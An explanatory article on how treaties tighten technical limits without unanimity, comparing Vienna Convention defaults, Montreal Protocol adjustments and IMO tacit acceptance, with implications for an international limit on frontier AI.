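# How treaties tighten limits without unanimity, and what that means for a frontier AI limit

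## Why is it hard to change a limit written into a treaty?

Many treaties contain technical limits, such as how much of a chemical a country may produce or how much sulphur ship fuel may contain. These limits go out of date as science and industry change, but under the general law of treaties a new limit binds only the states that agree to it. Negotiators have therefore built faster procedures into some treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten a limit even for the countries that voted against it. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, a member that stays silent about a new limit is counted as accepting it. A member of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the equivalent agency for aviation, can give notice that its own rules differ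 from an international standard.

A limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would face the same difficulty. It would cap what the models can do, the computation used to train them, or the estimated risk of a catastrophe. Developers keep getting more capability out of the same computation, so a cap on computation that covered the most capable models one year could miss equally capable ones a few years later. Better safeguards might also justify a looser limit in time.

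### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state joins a treaty in stages, and its government can stop at any of them. Negotiators first draft a text and adopt it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for making and changing treaties, every state that drew up the text must consent to its adoption or, at an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting must vote for it. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Governments then sign. For most multilateral treaties, signing only announces an intention to join, although a signatory must meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

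The binding step is usually ratification, a formal notice of consent that the state deposits with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in the national parliament does not bind the state until it deposits that notice. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession. Either route makes the state a party once the treaty has entered into force, meaning that it has begun to bind. Negotiators normally set the number of states that must join before this happens. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications or their equivalent. Without such a threshold,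 a treaty enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound.

To amend a treaty, the parties have to go through all of this again. Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, the rules for making a treaty also govern an agreement to amend one, unless the treaty has its own procedure. To lower a cap from 100 to 50, the parties in effect have to conclude a small new treaty, and any government that was slow to ratify the original can delay again.

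Negotiators try to make treaties easier to change by putting the parts most likely to change in annexes. For example, the main text of the Montreal Protocol sets out the obligations and institutions, while its annexes list the chemicals. Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change lists each developed country's emission limit. Annexes are as binding as the main text, but the procedure for changing them is often simpler. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has a formal process for amending any part of it and a simplified one for administrative or technical changes to parts of its protocol and two annexes, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

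A number in an annex can still be controversial. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, restricts its annexes to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. Its final clauses, reproduced in the United Nations handbook on such clauses, let a party opt out of most annex changes by giving notice within a year. But the parties can change Annex III, which lists the chemicals covered by the convention's consent procedure, only by consensus, and the change then binds all of them. The negotiators seem to have kept the strictest rule for the annex that mattered most to trade.

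### What happens when only some parties accept

When a treaty has no amendment procedure, the default rules in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention apply. All the contracting states must receive notice of a proposed amendment, and each may take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment then binds only the states that become parties to it.

Suppose ten states have a treaty that caps each one's emissions of a pollutant at 100 units a year. At a conference, seven vote to cut the cap to 50 and three vote against, which meets the two-thirds majority needed to adopt the amendment. If the amending text has no rule on entry into force, the new cap does not take effect until all ten states have consented, so the three can block it by doing nothing. If the drafters instead set the threshold at seven ratifications and the seven ratify, the cap of 50 takes effect among them and the other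 three stay at 100. Between a state that accepted the amendment and one that did not, the old text still applies, because it is the only version to which both are parties.

Suppose seven of a treaty's ten parties accept an amendment that lowers a cap from 100 to 50. The new cap governs only 21 of the 45 pairs of parties, and the old cap governs the other 24. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) counts treaty relations in this way and finds that fragmentation grows quickly. In a six-party treaty, one holdout leaves five of the 15 pairs under the old text, and two holdouts leave nine. A state that joins the ten-party treaty after the amendment owes the cap of 50 to the seven and the cap of 100 to the other three, unless it declares otherwise.

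With a pollutant, total emissions matter more than which limit applies between each pair of states. If every state emits up to its cap, lowering the cap for all ten would cut emissions from 1,000 to 500. If three states don't accept the lower cap, emissions fall only to 650, and industry in those three keeps whatever cost advantage the looser cap gives it.

Some rules cannot work in two versions. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, but under the convention it bound only the parties that had accepted it. Applied literally, that rule would have given the committee ten members for some states and eighteen for others. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses, the parties instead treated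 the change as binding on everyone.

### Three questions for any procedure

The rules for amending a treaty determine who adopts a change, when it enters into force, and whether it binds a party that disagrees. A treaty can be strict on one of these and loose on another. For example, amendments to the UN Charter bind every member, including those that voted against them. But they enter into force only when two-thirds of the members have ratified them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of those five has a veto that no other member has.

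The main choice for entry into force is between explicit acceptance, where a change takes effect only after enough parties formally accept it, and tacit acceptance, where it takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first. Tacit acceptance can still leave each party with a veto if one objection is enough to block the change. Under a 1958 agreement on approving motor vehicle parts, for example, an amendment to a regulation goes through unless even one country that applies the regulation objects within three months.

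An amendment can also become harder to bring into force as more states join the treaty. Some treaties require two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment but do not specify when to count the parties. The UN Secretary-General's practice is to count them at the time of acceptance, which the United Nations handbook calls the "moving target" approach. An amendment that needed 40 acceptances when a treaty had 60 parties will therefore need 60 once it has 90.

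### How states have answered them in environmental treaties

Bélanger and Morin, two political scientists at Laval University, measured how common each kind of answer is. They collected 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015, mostly from a database that the political scientist Ronald Mitchell runs, and read each one for rules on amending its main text or annexes. They found such rules in 335 agreements, a little under half. Many treaties have one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes, so the 335 agreements yielded 491 procedures.

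They then coded each procedure on adoption, entry into force and coverage (their word for whom the change binds). Each could take five values, including silence, which they interpreted in light of the Vienna Convention's defaults. States had used 52 of the 124 possible combinations. Merging those that left a state with a similar degree of control produced four families.

The strictest type of amendment procedure is the hard veto, with 166 procedures, or 34% of the total. No change takes effect until every party has consented, and it then binds all of them. The 2013 Arctic agreement on oil pollution uses a hard veto. Under a soft veto (100 procedures, 20%), each party can still block adoption, but once the text is adopted, a party that does not ratify it cannot hold up the others. Bélanger and Morin point out that this invites empty promises, because a government can join the consensus to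 avoid blame for blocking it and then never ratify.

The largest group is the soft majority, with 193 procedures (39%), in which a qualified majority can adopt a change over objections and the objectors can stay outside it. The UN climate convention is typical. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, but three-quarters of all parties must then accept it, and it binds only those that do. Under a hard majority (30 procedures, 6%), objectors cannot opt out of a change the majority adopts, so they must be bound by it or leave the treaty. In 14 of these 30 procedures, a party that fails to accept the change is automatically removed from the treaty. The other 16 can bind a state against its will, but most concern minor matters, and parties had never used the few that covered important ones. Two further procedures were worded too unclearly to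 classify.

More than half of all amendment procedures give each party a veto over adopting a change. Bélanger and Morin found no trend towards looser procedures over the decades, and found that the hard veto is more common in treaties that include a major power.

### Does having a procedure lead to more amendments?

Treaties with an amendment procedure seem to be amended more often than those without one. For the 664 treaties with amendment records, Bélanger and Morin report an average of 1.42 amendments where the treaty has a procedure and 0.10 where it has none. Most treaties in both groups have never been amended. Among treaties with at least one amendment, the averages are 5.58 and 2.33, which implies that about a quarter of the treaties with a procedure have been amended, against roughly one in 23 of the others.

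Treaties with soft-majority procedures average 2.75 amendments, compared with 1.40 for hard majority, 0.87 for hard veto and 0.62 for soft veto. The hard-majority figure is no higher than the overall average. The paper's explanation is that removing the opt-out makes outvoting a state riskier, because the majority may drive out a state whose cooperation it needs. Only 30 procedures are hard-majority, so this is suggestive at most.

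The gap between 1.42 and 0.10 can't be credited to amendment procedures alone, because treaties with a procedure differ in other ways. Negotiators write amendment clauses where they expect to need them, and a treaty on catch quotas would probably be revised more than one that sets up a research body, whatever its clauses. Treaties with a procedure also have more parties, with a median of 13 against 6, and a handful of neighbours can often just renegotiate. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental agreements, links provisions that restrict economic activity with higher numbers of amendments, which may simply be because treaties that cost somebody money attract more revision.

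Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tried to separate some of these influences. For 371 environmental treaties, they modelled the time from signature, or from the latest formal change, to the next formal change. They controlled for subject, number of signatories, how demanding the treaty was, and how far the signatories' preferences diverged. Treaties with clauses on amending or supplementing them still changed at about twice the rate of others. They were amended at about five times the rate, but there was no detectable difference in how often they gained protocols (separate agreements that add to a treaty). Most of these clauses concern amendments, so this is the pattern one would expect if the clauses contribute to the higher rate of change.

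This evidence doesn't prove that designing a treaty to be adaptable causes parties to adapt it. Laurens and colleagues acknowledge that the same unmeasured conditions may lead drafters to design an adaptable treaty and parties to adapt it later. Another of their results changed when they removed a single heavily amended treaty, the IMO's MARPOL convention on pollution from ships. A procedure probably helps parties that already want to revise their treaty, but we can't tell from these data how much. Counting amendments also doesn't show whether the parties tightened anything.

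### Where the three procedures belong

The Montreal Protocol, IMO and ICAO procedures fall into two of the four families.

| Procedure | Who adopts the change | When it enters into force | Does it bind a dissenter? | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | On a set date, without ratification | Yes | Hard majority |
| IMO tacit acceptance | The parties, by a two-thirds vote | On a set date, unless enough parties object first | Not if it objects in time | Soft majority |
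| ICAO standard | ICAO's Council of elected member states, by a two-thirds vote | On a set date, unless most member states disapprove | Not if it files a difference | Soft majority |

ICAO fits least well, because the survey doesn't cover aviation standards and an elected council votes instead of all the parties. The Montreal Protocol is more surprising, because its adjustments bind dissenters on a matter of real economic weight, which Bélanger and Morin found states almost never allow. An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical that the parties already control, and is legally distinct from an amendment. The parties have used adjustments repeatedly.

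## How does the Montreal Protocol bind a country that votes against a tighter limit?

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment binds even the countries that voted against it, and they can lawfully keep the old limit only by leaving the treaty. So far, though, the parties have apparently agreed on every adjustment without a vote.

### From an assessment to a binding limit

An adjustment has to rest on evidence. At least every four years, the parties must review their controls in light of current science, technology and economics. Three panels of outside experts write reports for these reviews on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of losing it, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The technology panel alone has over 150 volunteer members, according to *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental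 meetings. The panels have no vote, and the parties don't have to follow their findings, but a government that opposes a cut has to argue against a published assessment as well as other governments.

The consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the Secretariat to send a proposed adjustment to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, which gives governments time to consult their industries. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort". Article 2(9) has no test for when those efforts have failed, so a delegation that wanted a vote would presumably have to convince the meeting that more talks were pointless.

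Once the parties adopt the adjustment, the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies every party. The new limit enters into force six months after that notice, unless the parties' decision sets another date, and is then "binding on all Parties". The procedure has no stage at which a party can object. Its legal basis is each country's consent to Article 2(9), which it gave when it joined the treaty.

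For example, the parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The Secretary-General sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1995). The parties had chosen a later date, 1 January 1997, for the pesticide methyl bromide.

### Whose votes count

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment that went to a vote needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Suppose 30 parties consume a total of 1,000 tonnes a year, and two of them consume 300 and 250 tonnes. If the other 28 all vote for a cut, they have 93% of the votes but only 45% of the consumption, and the cut fails. The largest users could therefore block a cut by voting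 together.

The drafters made it harder to cancel a promised cut than to deepen one. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* committed the parties to halving their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

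In London in 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test in Article 2(9) with a double majority. The two-thirds vote must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting (Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment*, 1990). Article 5 limits the first group to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals on the original list.

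The consumption test had favoured industrialised countries, which used most of the chemicals in 1990. It would soon have favoured developing countries instead, because they had ten more years to comply and their share of the remaining consumption would have kept rising as industrialised countries cut theirs to zero. The double majority gives each group a permanent veto, however much of a chemical it still uses. The parties could not make this change by adjustment, so they had to amend the treaty and then wait for governments to ratify the amendment.

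Suppose 150 parties vote on an adjustment, 105 of them developing countries. It needs at least 100 votes, including at least 53 from the developing countries and 23 from the other 45 parties. If all the developing countries vote for it and all the others vote against, it fails despite having 70% of the votes. If 23 of the others switch sides, it passes with 128 votes and binds the 22 that vote against it. If all 45 of the others vote for it, at least 55 developing countries must join them to reach 100 votes.

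In this example, 23 industrialised countries can block a tighter limit, so the 27 members of the European Union could do it by voting together. Blocking one takes 51 votes among developing countries. No country can block a limit alone, however large its industry, and a powerful state would find this the hardest feature to accept.

### What an adjustment cannot do

Article 2(9) applies only to controlled substances, chemicals that the parties have already listed in an annex. It lets the parties change how much of these substances each country may produce or consume, and by when. They can also change a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much harm a kilogram does compared with a standard CFC. In 1995 they lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, which reduced every country's calculated total without any change in what its farmers used.

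Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, with ratification, under Article 2(10) and the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

The parties used both procedures at one meeting in Montreal in September 1997. They adopted adjustments that brought forward the phase-out of methyl bromide, and an amendment that set up licensing for trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) reproduces the notice in which the Secretary-General announced both on 5 December 1997. The adjustments entered into force for all parties on 5 June 1998. The amendment would enter into force on 1 January 1999 if 20 parties had ratified it by then, and any party that ratified later would join 90 days after depositing its ratification. The United States ratified it in 2003.

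The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how long the second route can take. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants and do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties negotiated for seven years before they adopted it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). It entered into force on 1 January 2019, and by October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it. The other 23 have no HFC limit to meet. They may still ratify it, since all the earlier amendments eventually reached 197 parties, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes.

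Kigali also expanded what the parties can adjust. HFCs are now controlled substances, so the parties could speed up their phase-down under Article 2(9). The amendment also lets them adjust the global warming potentials in the annexes, which convert tonnes of HFCs into a common measure of warming. A faster schedule would presumably bind only the countries that have ratified Kigali, because a country with no HFC schedule has nothing to adjust. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group that wants a faster phase-down, includes the United States, China and India among the countries that have ratified. A government therefore makes its real decision when it accepts control of a chemical, because a meeting of the parties can later tighten the schedule without its parliament's approval.

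Countries seem to understand this, and some resist even the early steps towards listing a chemical. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for scientific and technical information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and several other countries argued that farming depends on nitrous oxide and that a new commitment would put existing work at risk. Lesotho withdrew the proposal but said it might reintroduce it, explaining that the African countries needed to consult further.

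### Seven rounds, and apparently no vote

The parties have adopted seven rounds of adjustments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Five came in the first decade. In the table, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs that deplete less ozone, halons are chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and a phase-out date is the year the limit becomes zero, apart from exemptions.

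| Round | Chemicals | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs, halons | Phase-out in industrialised countries by 2000, where the 1987 text had only halved CFCs |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and others | CFC phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996, halons from 2000 to 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs, methyl bromide | Lower HCFC ceiling for industrialised countries; first HCFC phase-out date for developing countries, 2040; methyl bromide phase-out in industrialised countries by 2010 |
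| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide | Phase-out moved from 2010 to 2005 in industrialised countries, with a 2015 date for developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | CFCs, halons, methyl bromide | End dates for the extra production that industrialised countries could keep up to supply developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs | Phase-out in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040 |
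| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs | Exemptions for essential uses in industrialised countries |

Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, calls this approach "start and strengthen" in Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021). The Protocol at first covered five CFCs and three halons and required a modest cut, and the parties tightened it as the assessments came in. The CFC schedule moved fastest. The industrialised countries signed a treaty that would have halved their CFC use, and within five years they had agreed to end that use.

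An adjustment can also loosen a limit. The clearest example is the 2018 round, which mainly allowed some HCFC use that the earlier text would have banned from 2020. The parties acted after their technology panel reported that laboratories still needed the chemicals, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* records. They could use the same power to relax any schedule that proved unworkable.

An adjustment takes at least a year to go from proposal to binding effect, because the rules require six months' notice before the meeting and another six months after the depositary's letter. The parties have come fairly close to that minimum. The 2018 meeting opened on 5 November, so any proposal had to reach governments by early May. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) gives the date of entry into force as 21 June 2019, about 13.5 months later. Counted the same way, the 1990, 1995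 and 1997 rounds took between 14 and 15 months, and the 1992 round took about 16. These figures leave out the informal talks before a proposal, which can be long.

The Kigali Amendment took 26 months from adoption to entry into force because its text set a start date, and the 20 ratifications it needed had arrived more than a year before then. The larger difference between an amendment and an adjustment is coverage. An adjustment takes effect for all the parties to the schedule on the same day, while an amendment binds only the countries that have joined it. Azerbaijan approved the Kigali Amendment in October 2025, and by July 2026 it was asking the other parties how to apply limits whose first steps had taken effect years before it joined.

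Sources conflict on whether the parties have ever voted. In July 2026 Seki told delegates she hoped they would not have to vote on a committee seat, which would be the first vote under the Protocol. Sentient Media, a news site, reported that the Protocol "didn't vote on anything until 2016", which implies a vote that year. Seki has worked on the ozone treaties since 1988, so her account is probably more reliable. Even if the parties did vote in 2016, they adopted no adjustment that year.

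A dispute over a committee seat shows how far the parties will go to avoid voting. In November 2025 Czechia nominated itself for the committee that reviews countries' compliance. Twenty-four parties spoke in support, but Russia objected that Czechia did not have the backing of its regional group. The parties did not vote. The meeting closed after midnight with the seat still empty and a decision to hold an extraordinary meeting eight months later. That meeting started almost an hour late while delegates negotiated, and then appointed Azerbaijan by acclamation. This habit of avoiding votes gives each delegation back some of the blocking power it loses under Article 2(9).

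### Why governments accepted the risk of being outvoted

Governments accepted Article 2(9) as part of a larger bargain. The treaty gave them ways to cope with a limit they disliked and made it expensive to stay out.

The last protection is the right to withdraw. Under Article 19, a party may give notice any time after its first four years under the basic CFC limit, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary's notice, so a country that decided to leave only after losing a vote would be bound by the new limit for a while. This would usually matter little, because the cuts themselves tend to fall due years after the adjustment takes effect. Every country is now a party, so no country has left for good.

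However, a country that withdrew to keep using a chemical could lose its foreign suppliers and customers. Under the London text, parties must ban trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the Protocol. For each chemical, this includes countries that have rejected the controls on it, even if they are parties to everything else. A meeting of the parties can lift the ban for a country that shows it is complying with the controls anyway.

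The parties can exempt uses that have no good replacement. When they agreed in 1990 to end halon use by 2000, they made an exception for "essential uses for which no adequate alternatives are available" (text reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Later schedules contain similar clauses. The parties decide together which uses qualify, so a country cannot exempt itself. A party may also transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined output stays within the limits.

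Developing countries could delay compliance with the controls by ten years, and in 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying, which are the extra costs of switching to other chemicals and equipment. Under the London text, a developing country that cannot comply because the funding or technology has not arrived may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. When the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs in 2007, they again promised to help developing countries obtain substitutes.

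Countries still argue over the Fund's budget. In May 2026 the technology panel's task force estimated that the Fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. Donor governments thought the estimate was too high and pointed to large unspent balances. In November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. If developing countries come to think the Fund is too small, a faster HFC schedule will be harder to agree on, whatever the voting rule allows.

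The availability of substitutes probably mattered most. Industry had no obvious replacement for CFCs when the talks began, and governments were reluctant to impose costs that nobody could estimate. The parties therefore started with a partial cut and tightened it as alternatives became available. By 2016, HFCs also had substitutes for many of their uses, which is one reason the Ozone Secretariat gives for controlling them under the Protocol instead of the climate convention. Being outvoted is less of a threat to a country when its factories can switch to another product, and there might be no comparable substitute for frontier AI.

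### Methyl bromide

The bargain was harder to keep for methyl bromide because substitutes were poorer and the users were organised. Farmers use it to fumigate soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and shippers use it to kill pests in cargo. The parties added it to the Protocol by amendment in 1992. In 1995 they adjusted the schedule for industrialised countries so that consumption would fall by a quarter from 2001, by half from 2005, and to zero from 2010. The limits still did not cover fumigation for quarantine or before shipment.

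When the parties set a zero limit on methyl bromide in 1995, they exempted "critical agricultural uses". In 1997 they moved the end date from 2010 to 2005 and, in the same adjustment, widened the exemption to "critical uses". They also agreed that a use would count as critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It is hard to see the United States, a major user, accepting the earlier date without the broader exemption.

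The dispute then shifted to how much methyl bromide the exemptions would cover. Each country had to nominate its critical uses, a committee of experts reviewed them, and the parties decided on the quantities. At the end of 2003 the parties could not agree on the amounts for 2005, mainly because of the size of the American request, so they held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. There they allowed the United States about 35% of its 1991 consumption for 2005, the first year of the ban, and capped new production and imports at about 30% of the 1991 level. A US appeals court ruled in 2006 that American courts could not enforce such decisions.

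The binding rule arguably failed, because a limit of zero still allowed more than a third of the original amount. The exemption mostly helped one powerful country, and farmers in countries that had already switched had reason to feel cheated. Growers who expected more exemptions also had less incentive to change.

But the exemptions worked very differently from an opt-out. The United States had to justify each use, ask the other parties for a quantity, and then apply again. Its exemptions shrank over the following decade, and the last was for 2016. By November 2026 so little was left to review that the parties told the methyl bromide committee to report only every two years. If the 1997 schedule had been part of the amendment adopted at the same meeting, it would not have bound the United States until 2003. Because it was an adjustment, it bound the United States from June 1998, and American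 growers went through the cuts of 1999, 2001 and 2003 under it.

The case does not show what happens when a majority overrules a major power. The United States had joined the consensus on the 2005 date, and it disputed the terms of an exception it had helped to write. The other parties might have won a vote on the exemptions, but they chose to hold a special meeting and grant a generous allowance instead.

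### How much the voting rule contributed

The Protocol's parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and people often credit the adjustment procedure. Article 2(9) gives the parties the power to adopt a limit by majority vote and the power to bind every party without ratification. These powers need weighing separately. The parties have bound every party without ratification seven times, but they seem never to have adopted a limit by majority vote.

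Supporters of majority voting answer that the possibility of a vote makes countries compromise. "The only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote," Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Sentient Media. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), an advocacy paper, makes the same argument and contrasts treaties that allow voting with the UN climate convention. Saudi Arabia blocked the voting options in the convention's draft rules of procedure, so the parties have had to work by consensus ever since.

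The argument is plausible, since a country that knows it can be outvoted has reason to drop its objection before a vote in exchange for an exemption or more time. It is also nearly impossible to test, because there would be no vote whether the threat worked or everyone agreed anyway. The climate comparison does not settle the question, because cutting fossil fuels costs far more than replacing refrigerants and affects every part of an economy. A large country may also not worry much about a threat that the parties would not carry out even over a committee seat.

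The Kigali Amendment gives a rough idea of how the Protocol works without automatic binding. It relies on ratification, but its members still have the Fund, the expert panels and substitutes for many uses. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all the parties have met their first targets. That suggests that money and technology can achieve much of a phase-down without automatic binding. The 23 countries that have not ratified make planning harder, because planners have to budget for phase-downs that may not happen, but the countries that have ratified hold over 92% of the world's population.

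Binding every country does not guarantee compliance. Unreported emissions of CFC-11 appeared in the atmosphere between 2013 and 2019, after the phase-out date. Scientists estimate that unreported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, were between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes in 2023. In November 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in HCFCs because it had ignored repeated reminders to cut its use. The HCFC schedule for developing countries came from the adjustments of 1995 and 2007, so the parties imposed this sanction over a limit that no parliament had ratified.

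Automatic binding probably made the most difference to HCFCs in developing countries. In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to move the phase-out date from 2040 to 2030 for all these countries at once. An amendment would have let each government keep the 2040 date until it ratified the new one, which would have given its manufacturers a reason to press for delay. The Fund and the new refrigerants made the earlier date affordable, but under the adjustment no country could gain by waiting for the others to go first.

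## How does the International Maritime Organization treat silence as acceptance?

A government that loses an IMO vote on a new shipping rule can still refuse the rule, a right that the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up. But it must do so in writing before a deadline. If it says nothing, IMO counts it as having accepted.

### Six amendments that never took effect

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for how merchant ships are built, equipped and run. Governments wrote the first version after the Titanic sank in 1912. The 1960 version entered into force in 1965, and its parties adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973. None took effect, because too few governments formally accepted them, according to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how its treaties work.

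Amendments to the early IMO treaties needed explicit acceptance, usually by two-thirds of the parties, so the number of acceptances required rose as states joined. The current version of SOLAS, which dates from 1974, needed only 25 states, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, to enter into force. Two-thirds of its present parties would be about 112 states.

Opposition doesn't seem to have been the main reason the amendments stalled. In 1974 governments put all six into a new convention with minor changes, so they were apparently content with rules they had left unaccepted for up to eight years. Formal acceptance requires work by ministries and sometimes parliaments, and a change to ships' fire equipment is rarely urgent for either.

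In the 1970s, negotiators changed treaty procedure so that a government's silence would count as acceptance of technical amendments. The 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships (MARPOL) and SOLAS 1974 all provide for this procedure, known as tacit acceptance. Governments still had to accept the new procedure itself explicitly, and SOLAS 1974, adopted in November of that year, did not enter into force until May 1980.

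### Article VIII of SOLAS, step by step

A government that wants to change SOLAS sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who must circulate it at least six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All SOLAS parties may take part in the committee's decision, including any that are not IMO members. Adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present. i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, a page in a maritime law database, reproduces these rules in full.

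The Secretary-General then sends the adopted text to every party, which starts a two-year period for objections. The committee can set a different period of at least one year, again by a two-thirds vote. Unless enough parties object to block it, the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later for every party except those that objected.

If a government proposes a new lifeboat standard on 1 January 2027, the committee can adopt it on 1 July 2027 at the earliest. With the shortest objection period, governments have until July 2028 to object, and the standard takes effect in January 2029, two years after the proposal. With the default period, it takes effect in January 2030. Tacit acceptance is much slower than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, which can bind every party about a year after the proposal. Most of the difference comes from the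 objection period, which the Protocol doesn't have.

Disasters have pushed the parties to bring new rules into force in close to the minimum time. The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium in March 1987. Governments adopted new ferry rules in April 1988, which took effect in October 1989. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they adopted security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect on 1 July 2004. IMO says rules usually take 18 to 24 months from adoption to entry into force.

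Some amendments take much longer because the committee chooses a later date. A set adopted in May 1998 took effect in July 2002, and amendments from 2016, 2017 and 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020. Shipowners and inspectors probably find one start date easier to handle than several.

The parties can also amend SOLAS at a special conference, if one government requests it and a third of the parties agree. The conference adopts changes by a two-thirds majority, and the same rules on objections apply unless the conference decides otherwise. Governments adopted the 2002 security rules this way, and also a second round of ferry rules in November 1995, after the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic, killing more than 800 people.

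Two features of the treaty make a new rule easier to adapt to. A rule on the structure of ships applies only to ships whose construction begins after the rule takes effect, unless the amendment expressly provides otherwise. A party may also give notice, before an amendment enters into force, that it will delay applying the amendment for up to a year, or for longer if the committee allowed this when it adopted the amendment.

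### What silence can and cannot change

Tacit acceptance does not cover the SOLAS articles, which include the amendment procedure, or Chapter I of the annex, which deals with surveys, certificates and inspections in foreign ports. Changes to these still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and even then bind only those that accept them. So the parties cannot use silence to lower the blocking threshold or abolish the right to object.

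The rest of the annex is open to large changes. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* lists new chapters as well as new figures. In 1994 the parties added Chapter IX, which requires shipping companies to run safety management systems, and they have since added chapters on bulk carriers and on ships in polar waters. IMO's procedure therefore allows broader changes than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which cannot add a chemical. IMO's members can probably tolerate these broader changes because each can still opt out.

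Chapter I's exclusion from tacit acceptance has also proved easy to work around. In 1994 the parties added a regulation on port inspections of crews' ability to carry out essential safety procedures. They put it in a new Chapter XI, where tacit acceptance applied, and left the older inspection rules in Chapter I unchanged.

A state that joins SOLAS after an amendment has been accepted joins the convention as amended, so new members do not add to the mix of old and new rules that ordinary amendments create.

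MARPOL follows the same pattern as SOLAS, with a few differences. The objection period for its annexes can be as short as ten months, so an amendment can take effect 16 months after adoption, compared with 18 under SOLAS. Objections from a third of the parties are enough to block a change, while SOLAS requires more than a third. When the committee adopts an annex amendment, it may also decide to require explicit acceptance. Amendments to MARPOL's articles always require explicit acceptance, from two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world tonnage.

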